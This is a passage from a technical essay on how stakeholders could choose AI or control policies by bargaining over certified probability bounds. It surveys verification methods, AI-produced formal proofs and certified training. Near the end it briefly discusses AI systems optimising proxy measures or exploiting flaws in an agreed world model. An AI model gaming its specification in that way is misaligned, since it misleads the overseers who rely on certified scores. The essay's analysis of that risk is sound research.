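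The verifier may be able to skip many scores. Suppose there are 10 policies and 10 requirements, and the best policy's lowest score is far above every rival's highest. Under the egalitarian rule, one low score is enough to reject a rival, so the verifier only has to examine the best policy on all 10 requirements and each of the nine rivals on one. That is 19 scores out of 100. Huang and colleagues give this example for moves in a game.

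Sui and Tang tested how much work an algorithm can save in practice. Each evaluation reveals one candidate's exact loss in one scenario, and a candidate's risk is its average loss over the worst scenarios. Their method uses predictions to choose the next evaluation, but it stops only when guaranteed bounds settle the choice. On two public datasets about choosing between algorithms, it found the exact top three after 630 of 3,150 evaluations and 981 of 2,200, which is 1.14 and 1.18 times the smallest number that could have proved the same choice in hindsight. A version without historical data needed 709 and 1,144, while the certified methods that made no predictions needed at least 1,872 and 1,699. These tests looked up stored results, and every evaluation gave an exact value for the same amount of work, whereas a verifier usually narrows an interval gradually.

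A bad prediction in this method wastes effort but can't change the answer. The parties could use their best estimates in the same way. An estimate of 0.80 for A on requirement 2 is a reason to try to raise that lower bound, and nobody has to trust the estimate once the verifier has proved the new bound.

No method is guaranteed to save work in every case. Sui and Tang describe problems where one evaluation would settle the choice, but any deterministic, error-free method must sometimes carry out all n evaluations before it finds the right one. *Set Selection under Explorable Stochastic Uncertainty via Covering Techniques* (2022) reports a similar limit for comparing sums of unknown values. Taking logarithms turns Nash products into sums, so the Nash rule should have the same difficulty.

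### Refining the frontier

If the policies form a continuous range, the verifier can't check them one by one. In *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) instead generate successive approximations of the whole Pareto frontier. They found this much more efficient than earlier methods based on linear programming, which limited the size of the systems that people could analyse.

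*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) explains that this requires only a routine that finds the highest weighted sum of the scores, like the one in Hahn and colleagues' algorithm. The policies it finds bound the frontier from inside and their weighted sums bound it from outside, so the region between these bounds shrinks as the routine tries more weights.

One run of the routine can also confirm a proposed Nash agreement. Each party's gain is weighted by 1 divided by its gain under the proposal, so the proposal's weighted sum equals the number of parties. If the routine finds no higher sum, no policy or lottery has a larger Nash product. This is the stricter test for lotteries, applied to all policies at once.

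On the quarter circle with a fallback of (0, 0), the proposal (0.707, 0.707) gives each party a weight of 1.414. The highest weighted sum is exactly 2, so a single run confirms the agreement. If the routine had found a sum of 2.02, the parties would know that no policy's product was more than about 2% higher than the proposal's.

### Three ways to divide the effort

Suppose that one unit of effort on an interval halves the distance from each end to the true score, as each update does in the value iteration example. The verifier could spend the same effort on every interval until the test passes, make every interval equally narrow, or work only where the result could change the decision. For A and B, with a target width of 0.02 for the second method, the costs are:

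| Allocation | Total effort | Final widths, requirement 1 | Final widths, requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 8 units, 2 on each interval | 0.005 for A and B | 0.10 for A, 0.025 for B |
| Equal width | 8 units, 5 on A and 3 on B for requirement 2 | 0.02 for A and B | 0.0125 for A and B |
| Decision first | 3 units, all on A for requirement 2 | 0.02 for A and B | 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B |

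Equal effort divides the verification budget equally between the two parties' requirements. Party 2 may find this unfair because its interval under A is still 20 times as wide as party 1's. Equal width instead aims to make the parties' intervals the same width. Party 1 may object to this if it supplies half the budget, because all the work goes into party 2's requirement.

The decision-first method is meant to give the parties a choice that doesn't depend on whose requirement was easier to verify, which bargaining over lower bounds fails to do. It doesn't guarantee any party a particular amount of effort or precision, so it can leave an interval wide when tightening it wouldn't change the choice. Suppose a third policy has certified intervals of [0.10, 0.50] for party 1 and [0, 1] for party 2. Its product is at most 0.50, and B's is at least 0.504, so the verifier can reject it immediately.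 The equal-width method would put more effort into this policy than into A or B.

But the decision-first method may leave the winning policy with loose bounds, especially if it wins easily. A party that wants a strong guarantee for itself as well as the right choice could ask the verifier to use the rest of the budget on the chosen policy, which is by then the only one left to verify.

The parties can also stop early, because the bounds limit how much they could lose by choosing the leader. At the start, B leads, and its true product could be up to 0.225 below A's. After one unit of effort on A's second interval, A leads and the most they could lose is 0.089. This maximum loss falls to 0.029 after two units, and the choice is settled after three.

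### When the test never passes

More computation removes verifier slack but not model ambiguity. Suppose the world model allows A's satisfaction probability for requirement 2 to range from 0.60 to 0.85. Even if the verifier computes that interval exactly, A's Nash product could be anywhere from 0.474 to 0.689, which covers B's entire range.

By searching for bad worlds, the verifier can show that further proof won't settle the choice for A, even before it has removed all the slack. If it finds one possible world in which A's probability is 0.60, no sound lower bound for A can be above 0.60. A would need at least 0.69 to win, even if the other three scores were known exactly.

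Shared ambiguity can also make the test fail when one policy is better in every possible world, as in the earlier example where a crowd either stays calm or panics. Sui and Tang's proof that the test is necessary doesn't cover such cases. The verifier should then compare the policies within each world. If neither policy is better in every world, the parties need a more precise world model or another way to choose.

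Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, modelling and specification become the bottleneck. If they are right, ambiguity will account for a growing share of the width of certified intervals.

Near-ties take many more runs to settle. If B's true scores were 0.85 and 0.75, its Nash product would be 0.6375, just below A's 0.640, and settling the choice by simulation would take about 5.5 million runs of each policy instead of 4,200. *Maximin Action Identification* (2016), which studies choices based on the smallest score, addresses this by letting the algorithm stop when the leader's lower bound is within a small amount ε of the challenger's upper bound. The same rule works for Nash products. With ε = 0.01, about 220,000 runs would be enough, and the chosen policy's product would be within 0.01 of the best.

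When two options have nearly equal Nash products, the choice between them may still matter a lot to the parties. In this example, party 1's probability is 0.05 higher under B and party 2's is 0.05 lower. The parties could agree on a tie-break, such as a coin toss, before the verifier starts.

### What proofs cost

The easiest way to settle the choice depends on how much effort each proof takes. If a unit of effort on A's second interval counted 10 times as much as a unit elsewhere, the three units there would count as 30. The verifier could also settle the choice with two units on that interval and two on B's second interval, for a total of 22. *Orienting (hyper)graphs under explorable stochastic uncertainty* (2021) studies a related problem in which each unknown value has a known probability distribution and takes its own amount of effort to find, and the aim is to minimise the expected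 total effort.

Formal proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that language models now make formal proofs feasible for much more software. The company describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem.

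EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which feed a library unusual inputs to find crashes. They show that the compiled test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Claude patched some bugs along the way and failed to prove some targets. Any comparison with seL4 is rough, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel meets its specification, which is much more than not crashing.

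The effort needed to verify code still varies widely between similar tasks. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors instead. Leip's team had to reason about a routine for comparing two pieces of text, which has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on their x86 system but only 14 instructions and four jumps in a RISC-V version. On ARM, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions.

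Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model sometimes writes nonsense. People would still have to check that the definitions and the requirement match what they intend.

These results are about whether software can fail in a specified way, not how likely a policy is to satisfy a requirement. For an electricity grid, they could help establish that the control program won't crash. But whether hospitals keep their power also depends on storms, demand and equipment failures, and proofs about code don't bound how likely those are to cut the power. Easier software proofs could therefore tighten some parties' bounds long before others'.

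The verifier may run out of budget before the test passes, so the parties need to agree in advance on how to choose if that happens. If they fall back on lower bounds, their choice depends on the size of the budget. They choose B when there is no budget for further work and A when there is enough for one unit of work on A's second interval.

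## How unequal certified gaps are in practice

The effect of bargaining over lower bounds depends on how unequal the certified gaps are. No published study appears to have measured these gaps across competing stakeholders' requirements. The available evidence comes from papers that test verification methods on benchmark problems, where the gap ranges from less than a millionth to almost 1.

Even comparisons between tools are fairly new. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2025) reports on a friendly competition between programs that verify systems with random behaviour. It introduced a set of simplified benchmarks because many of these programs were previously not directly comparable.

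### Finite models

A verifier can shrink the gap almost to zero if the world model has finitely many states and exact transition probabilities. It uses *interval iteration*, the two-sided form of value iteration that produced the converging bounds for policy A's second requirement.

Ordinary value iteration gives only lower bounds on the probability of reaching a state, as Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, so it treats requirements unequally. A party that wants to reach a goal eventually needs this kind of bound. But if the requirement is to avoid a disaster forever, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the probability of failure, and so only an upper bound on the probability of satisfaction. Hartmanns and Kaminski's method uses the lower bound to guess an upper one, then proves the guess correct.

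Ordinary value iteration also has an unreliable stopping rule, because it stops when the values barely change. Suppose a system succeeds with probability 0.0000001 at each step and otherwise tries again. It is certain to succeed eventually, but the first update raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001. A program that stops when changes fall below 0.000001 would report a probability close to 0. Interval iteration would still have an upper bound of 1 at that point, so users could see that the result is imprecise.

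Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, wrote a version with a computer-checked proof that its bounds are valid, including the effects of rounding. They tested it on 49 benchmark problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. In every case the two bounds ended up less than 0.000001 apart, and no run reached the time limit of 10 minutes. (That time doesn't include building the model.)

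*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the method to models whose transition probabilities are intervals. The two bounds then approach the worst-case probability, so any ambiguity in the model remains.

If every party's requirement fitted a finite model of this size, bargaining over lower bounds would almost always give the same result as bargaining over true probabilities. Logic such as a network's switching rules may fit such a model, but temperatures, voltages and positions need other methods because they vary continuously.

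### Sampling

*Statistical model checking* means certifying a requirement by simulation. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the formulas for turning a count of successes into a confidence interval. For a margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs at most 9,701.

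The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower when the probability is near 0 or 1. With 9,701 runs, the margin is 0.01 for a requirement that holds half the time but only about 0.002 for one that holds 99% of the time. Since one batch of runs can test any number of requirements, the parties' certified gaps are more equal under sampling than under most other methods.

Many programs report intervals that are wrong more often than their stated error rate. Budde and colleagues surveyed programs' default methods. Of ten programs that choose the number of runs to achieve a given margin for a probability, only two used a method with a proved guarantee. A party whose bound came from one of the other eight might have a score that is too high.

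Sampling treats the parties much less equally when one of them cares about an average amount, such as the expected hours of blackout. A few very long blackouts can dominate the average without appearing in any simulation. In an example from Budde and colleagues with a rare, very large outcome, a textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is also the chance that a 1-in-1,000 event happens at least once in 500 runs.

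When the amount has no upper limit, Budde and colleagues can in practice give only a lower bound on its average. That works for a party that wants the amount to be large, but a party that wants fewer blackout hours needs an upper bound, so its certified score is vacuous however many simulations it runs. Budde and colleagues prove that an upper bound is possible in theory, but for one model with just five states, their method would have to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

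A one-year time limit solves this by capping blackout time at 8,760 hours. The resulting bound can still be loose, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to the largest possible amount. With 18,445 runs, the margin is about 88 hours. Budde and colleagues recommend another inequality that can at best halve the interval's width.

### Barriers and grids on the same system

For systems with continuous states, calculating the exact probability is usually intractable, so verifiers compute bounds instead. Some use a *stochastic barrier function*, which gives every state a nonnegative danger score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Let η be the highest score the system can start with, and β the most that the expected score can rise in one step from any safe state. After H steps, the expected score is at most η + βH. Since failure means a score of at least 1, the probability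 of failure is also at most η + βH, and the certified lower bound is 1 − (η + βH).

Another way is to divide the safe region into a grid of cells, as Hahn and colleagues did for their robot. The verifier bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other and finds the worst case in the resulting interval Markov model.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, applied both methods to a point that moves along a line. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and at each step it moves by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point must stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps, and the true probability that it does so from the worst starting point is 0.9884.

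| Method | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 | 0.987 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.828 | 0.161 |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.839 | 0.150 |
| Barrier, neural network | 0.802 | 0.186 |
| Grid of 20 cells | 0.751 | 0.237 |
| Grid of 100 cells | 0.975 | 0.013 |

The grid's bound approaches the true probability as the cells shrink, and Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that it always does under their assumptions. The barrier's bound stops improving at about 0.839, whatever the barrier's degree. This is because β applies the worst safe state's rate to every step, even if the system is rarely in that state. Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the effort by counting optimisation problems. A barrier needs one, which may be hard, while a grid needs a small one for every cell at every step, or about 1,000 for the finer grid here.

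The score x² makes the barrier calculation simple enough to do by hand. This score is at least 1 outside the safe region and at most 0.25² = 0.0625 at the start, and it rises on average by 0.1² = 0.01 per step. The certified bound over 10 steps is therefore 1 − 0.0625 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.8375, almost as high as the bound from the degree-16 polynomial. But x² has degree 2, and the automated search at that degree found a bound of only 0.001. Most of the gap between the degree-2 and degree-16 search results therefore arose because the search missed a good certificate, rather than from a limit on what degree-2 barriers can prove.

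Other work shows similar jumps. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) studies a system that halves its state at each step and adds a little noise. The certified probability of safety rises from 0.006 with polynomials of degree 3 to 0.108 with degree 6 and 0.389 with degree 10. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolbox and compares it with two existing programs in more than 30 case studies, on systems with one to six dimensions. In some cases the toolbox raised the bound from 0 to 1.0 on the same problem, so switching software could take a party from a vacuous bound to near certainty.

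The parties can also get upper bounds. A grid gives one if the verifier uses the best case in each cell instead of the worst. Barriers usually give only the lower bound, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that a similar construction can produce upper bounds.

A grid can give tighter bounds without smaller cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) discusses models that also bound the probability of moving to whole groups of cells, and reports that its own tighter models take more computation.

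### Certificates for neural controllers

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, certify controllers that are neural networks. Their requirements are *reach-avoid* requirements, meaning that the system must reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. To prove that this happens with probability at least ρ, they use a *reach-avoid supermartingale*:

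1. Train a second neural network to give every state a positive score. The score must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, and it must fall on average at each step until the system reaches the goal.
2. To fail, the system would have to raise its score from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ). Because the score falls on average, this happens with probability at most 1 − ρ.
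3. Check the conditions at a grid of points, and use a limit on how steeply the network's output can change to cover the points in between.
4. If the check fails, refine the grid or train the network further and try again.

High probabilities require steep scores. For ρ = 0.8 the score has to rise from 1 to 5 between the starting region and the unsafe one, but for ρ = 0.999999 it has to rise from 1 to 1,000,000. Steeper scores require a finer grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network on the logarithm of the score, which has to rise only from 0 to 1.6 for ρ = 0.8 and from 0 to 13.8 for ρ = 0.999999. They also calculate tighter limits on the steepness.

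They compared this with their own implementation of the older method. A method succeeded if at least eight of ten training runs finished within 30 minutes. The table gives the highest ρ each method proved, with average times in seconds.

| Benchmark | Older method | Time | New method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 699 | 0.999999 | 42 |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | – | 0.999999 | 175 |
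| Pendulum | 0.8 | 721 | 0.999999 | 137 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 252 | 0.999999 | 137 |

Nobody needs a simulation to see how tight the new bounds are. A probability can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 0.000001.

The first two rows may come closest to showing two stakeholders with different requirements for the same kind of system. The older method proved 0.999 for one layout of the goal and unsafe regions but couldn't prove even 0.8, the lowest value tested, for the other. If two parties had bargained over those certificates, one would have had a bound near 1 and the other a vacuous bound. With the newer method, both would have had 0.999999.

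The layout affects how steep a certificate must be, because the score has to rise fully between the starting region and the nearest unsafe state. If one party's unsafe region is ten times closer to the start than another's, its certificate must be at least ten times as steep for the same ρ, and the grid must be correspondingly finer in every dimension. The party with the nearer unsafe region will tend to get the looser bound, even if the controller avoids both regions equally well.

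The comparison is imperfect because the training also adjusts the controller, so the two methods may certify different controllers. Parties also have to choose the target probability ρ beforehand. If the true probability is 0.98 and they ask for a proof of 0.99, they get nothing, so they need to try several values. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also fixes the target in advance, for neural certificates of continuous-time systems.

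### Time, goals and dimensions

Longer requirements usually get wider gaps from barriers, because the bound loses β at every step. With the score x² for the point on a line, the results are:

| Steps | True probability | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The true probabilities for 50 and 90 steps come from a standard approximation for random walks, not a published test. If two parties wanted the same thing from this system, one for 10 steps and the other for 90, the second would get a nearly vacuous bound.

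*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) reduces this problem by using a different function for each number of remaining steps. The bound then loses a separate amount at each step instead of the same worst-case amount every time. If each function matched the exact probability of failure in the remaining time, there would be no gap. Polynomials can only approximate that probability, but the new certificates were consistently tight in tests with moving obstacles.

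If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no method can help with a requirement that has no time limit. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the probability of staying safe forever is 0 unless the system can settle into a region it never leaves. Without such a region, a party that requires permanent safety has a true score of 0 under every policy, so it should specify a time period.

Requirements to reach a goal have an extra difficulty because, with no time left, the probability of success jumps from 0 outside the goal to 1 inside it. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) bounds this probability from below with a smooth function, which can't match the jump. The method therefore allows some slack there, which keeps the bound valid but lowers it. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers certify lower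 bounds for reach-avoid requirements in general because the exact probability is usually intractable.

The number of variables matters most for grids. The finer grid for the point on a line has 100 cells. At the same resolution, a system with four variables needs 100 million cells, as many as in the largest models Kohlen and colleagues tested, and one with six needs a trillion. Laurenti and Lahijanian warn that barriers also become much harder to find as variables are added, but at a fixed degree the growth is milder than for grids. A polynomial of degree 4 has 5 coefficients with one variable and 210 with six.

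Badings and colleagues ran into the same limit. For a robot with three state variables, their method proved a probability bound of 0.9999 in 400 seconds but couldn't prove one of 0.999999. In a preliminary test with four variables, it proved bounds up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

These differences probably favour parties with narrow technical concerns. The company could verify its requirement in a small model, because whether a power line overheats might depend on a few variables, but a hospital's power supply depends on many lines, the weather and the repair crews.

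### Proportional, constant or a ceiling

Who gains from certified bounds depends on how the gap changes as policies improve, and few experiments vary the policy. Some barriers stop improving at 0.839 even with more effort on a single policy, but a better policy might get a higher bound, so this is not evidence of a ceiling across policies.

Suppose the policies for the point on a line differ in how well they dampen disturbances, and the verifier uses the score x² for all of them. The requirement is to stay safe for 10 steps, and the true probabilities again come from the approximation for random walks.

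| Standard deviation of each step | True probability | Certified lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The gap shrinks as the policy improves, so it is neither proportional nor constant. The true probability rises by 24% between the second and third rows, while the certified bound rises by 56%. With a fallback of 0, the Nash rule would therefore favour this requirement over one with exact scores, even though this requirement is harder to verify. The fixed score also caps the certified bound at 0.9375, even for a policy with no disturbances, but a verifier could avoid this by choosing a new barrier for each policy.

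If the number of runs is fixed, sampling with Hoeffding's formula gives a constant gap on average, while the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a gap that shrinks as the probability rises above 0.5. Interval iteration leaves practically no gap.

The older neural certificates come closest to a ceiling. On the pendulum they reached 0.8 and failed at 0.9, although a better method could prove 0.999999. That ceiling depends on a 30-minute limit. More time might raise it, but probably only slowly, because the steepness needed grows so fast with ρ. Under all four bargaining rules, ceilings hurt the party whose requirement is hard to verify, so parties should worry most about this shape.

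None of these methods naturally gives a proportional gap. An allowance for errors in the world model comes closest, since it could multiply every score by the same factor, but the certified gap doesn't include such errors.

In practice the gap may not follow any of these curves. The degree-2 search missed a certificate for a bound of 0.8375, and Badings and colleagues' four-variable test succeeded or failed depending on the random seed. Two policies with the same true probability can therefore get very different bounds by luck. Running the verifier several times and keeping the highest proved bound would reduce this bias between policies.

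### Requirements that nobody can write down

All these methods need a formal requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as a robot avoiding collisions or a controller staying within a safe region.

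Harm in general is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm, and the existing formal definitions of harm are theoretical proposals.

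If a party's requirement has no formal specification, a verifier has nothing to check, so the party's certified score is effectively 0 for every policy. As with any vacuous bound, the parties must then either let the requirement block every agreement or drop it. Faster computers and better proof methods won't help until someone writes the specification.

The party could use a substitute that is easier to define. How safe this is depends on whether the substitute guarantees the original requirement. Suppose a household robot must not injure anyone by bumping into them, and the specification requires it to stay at least a metre away from people. Keeping that distance prevents such injuries, so any lower bound for the substitute is also a lower bound for the original, but it may be a very loose one. If the robot keeps its distance with probability 0.72, the verifier proves a lower bound of 0.70,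 and the true probability of no injury is 0.99, then the gap is 0.29. Only 0.02 of that comes from the verifier, and the rest comes from the substitute.

Many substitutes are only correlated with what people care about. For example, a chatbot might have to avoid advice that a trained classifier labels as harmful. A proof that it does so with probability 0.98 guarantees nothing about actual harm, because the classifier can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such measures can diverge from the real goal when an AI system optimises for them. The party's certified score could then be higher than its true satisfaction probability, and it would lose protection under the egalitarian rule.

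Sometimes it helps to specify the behaviour of the whole system. It is hard to define what it means for a car's vision software to recognise every object correctly, but easier to define a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues also list some valuable requirements that are simple to state, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They expect AI systems to help with harder cases by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding situations where two candidates differ. Until then, a party worried about harmful advice, unlike one worried about a particular pathogen, can't bring a precise requirement to the negotiation.

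## How developers and stakeholders respond when only certified scores count

The comparisons so far hold policies, requirements and proofs fixed. If only certified scores count, people have reasons to change all three. Developers can train policies to be easier to verify. Stakeholders can reword their requirements and choose which proofs to pay for and which to keep to themselves.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. A sound bound limits the problem, because nobody can push the certified lower bound l above the true satisfaction probability p. But a policy trained for certified scores can get worse in ways that no certificate covers, and it can exploit mistakes in the world model or in the wording of a requirement.

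### Training for the verifier

In the thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple wants developers to train systems that the verifier can certify. The proposed gatekeeper includes a training loop that adapts a powerful AI model into "a neural network with high verifiability". The hope was that a controller trained this way would also outperform uncertified ones, at least in simulation. ARIA cancelled that work, so the best evidence comes from image classifiers.

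A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label and no small change to the pixels alters that label. Its *certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves this. *Certified training* uses a proof method during training:

1. Take a training image, along with every image that differs from it by at most a set amount per pixel.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's score for each label over all these images.
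3. Give the correct label its lowest possible score and the other labels their highest, and measure how wrong the network would then be.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that error, and repeat.

The usual method for the second step is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and subtracting that from 2 gives an output that also lies in [0, 2].

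*CTBENCH* compares the main training methods using the same network design and verifier. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, when each colour value can change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training trains the network on altered images found by an attack and doesn't use proofs. MTL-IBP combines adversarial training with IBP.

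| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | About 0% | 72.4% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

A successful attack proves that the network isn't robust on that image, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true share of robust images. The last two columns therefore give an interval for that share. For adversarial training, the interval is almost uninformative because the verifier proved nothing about any of the first 10 images, with 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training narrows the interval to about 3 percentage points with MTL-IBP and 0.1 with IBP, but ordinary accuracy is 10 to 21 points lower than with adversarial training.

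*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for variational autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Certified performance improved greatly, but ordinary performance fell somewhat.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) used five different methods to train the same network to recognise handwritten digits, and found that methods with tighter bounds produced worse networks (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*). They scored each method's tightness by how much it could prove about an ordinary network.

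| Method used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect optimiser would never do worse with a strictly tighter method, because that method certifies at least as many images on any network, including the best network for the looser method. But real training follows the local slope of the error, and Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter methods make this slope misleading.

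One example is the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight that training can change. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is exactly 1, and IBP finds this. CROWN also gives a bound of 1 when w is at most 0, but its bound is only w when w is positive. The CROWN bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, and its slope before that point does not indicate the drop. Other tight methods avoid such jumps, but their bounds depend on the weights in complicated ways, so training can get stuck.

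Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, smooth out the jumps by averaging over small random changes to the weights. On a medium-sized network for CIFAR-10, CROWN (also called DeepPoly) then gave a certified accuracy of 59.3%, versus 56.4% for MTL-IBP, and ordinary accuracy was also higher. This supports the explanation, but the method still requires too much computation for the largest standard network, and in their tests on a small network IBP remained better for larger pixel changes.

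The success of IBP also depends on the network adapting to it. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) divide the width of the smallest possible interval for an output by the width that IBP calculates. The ratio is 1 if IBP is exact. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.001 after adversarial training, with ordinary accuracy of 81%, and 0.80 after IBP training, with ordinary accuracy of 63%.

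IBP is loose when positive and negative effects cancel, as in the earlier example of x − x. For a network with two linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have effects of the same sign. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and no zero effects, the designer can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Training for IBP therefore makes a network easier to verify partly by restricting what it can compute. A milder version of this training is often enough. One method in their comparison had a ratio of only 0.03 and a certified accuracy of 62%, compared with 51% for IBP.

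### The state of certified training in 2026

Certified training has improved, but less than individual papers suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for each method's best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 task in the table, the SABR method reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy, up from 79.2% and 62.8% in its original paper.

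Progress has stalled in the setting where pixels can change by 8 instead of 2. Certified accuracy is still around 35%, and the older methods remain among the best. *CTBENCH* includes an adversarially trained network that classified 42% of images correctly under attack in this setting, and 79% without an attack. If its true robustness is close to 42%, the best available policy gets no credit under certified scoring, and a party that cared about robustness would face something like a ceiling on how much of it could be certified.

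Kaulen and colleagues also found a Goodhart effect in how researchers report results. Researchers commonly choose a method's settings by certified accuracy on the test images themselves. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, every method's results for small pixel changes were worse. Each proof is still valid for its own image, but the share of test images with proofs overstates the share to expect among new images.

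An agreed world model can fail in a similar way. The verifier's bound holds for that model however hard the developers train against it, but training may produce policies that score well only because the model is wrong somewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues' simple allowance for model error covers such policies only if its limit on the error also holds for them.

### A better bound or a different policy

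Since l equals p minus the gap, a certified score can rise because the policy behaves better or because the gap shrinks. If the gap shrinks enough, the score can rise while the policy gets worse. In the CIFAR-10 results, switching from adversarial training to MTL-IBP raises certified robustness by about 64 percentage points, but true robustness could have changed by anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 68. If the attacks found nearly all the failures, true robustness fell by about 5 points.

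Suppose party 1 cares about ordinary accuracy, party 2 cares about robustness, and the fallback is (0, 0). If they bargain over certified lower bounds, the Nash rule selects the MTL-IBP network over the adversarially trained one, because the product of the latter's scores is about 0. On the true scores, the adversarially trained network is better if its true robustness is above 60% and worse if it is below 57%. Its 72% accuracy under attack is consistent with either case.

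To separate the two effects, the parties can run the old and new proof methods on the old policy. Any increase in the certified score comes from a better bound, since the behaviour is the same. They can then simulate the old and new policies to see whether the true scores changed.

### From classifiers to policies with several requirements

Experiments with controllers are closer to the stakeholders' problem. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers to bring a system back to a stable state. A verifier proves that this works by checking that an energy-like score falls at every step from anywhere in a given region. Compared with the previous best method, theirs cut verification time for a simulated drone from 8.9 hours to 0.8 and made the proved region 164 times as large.

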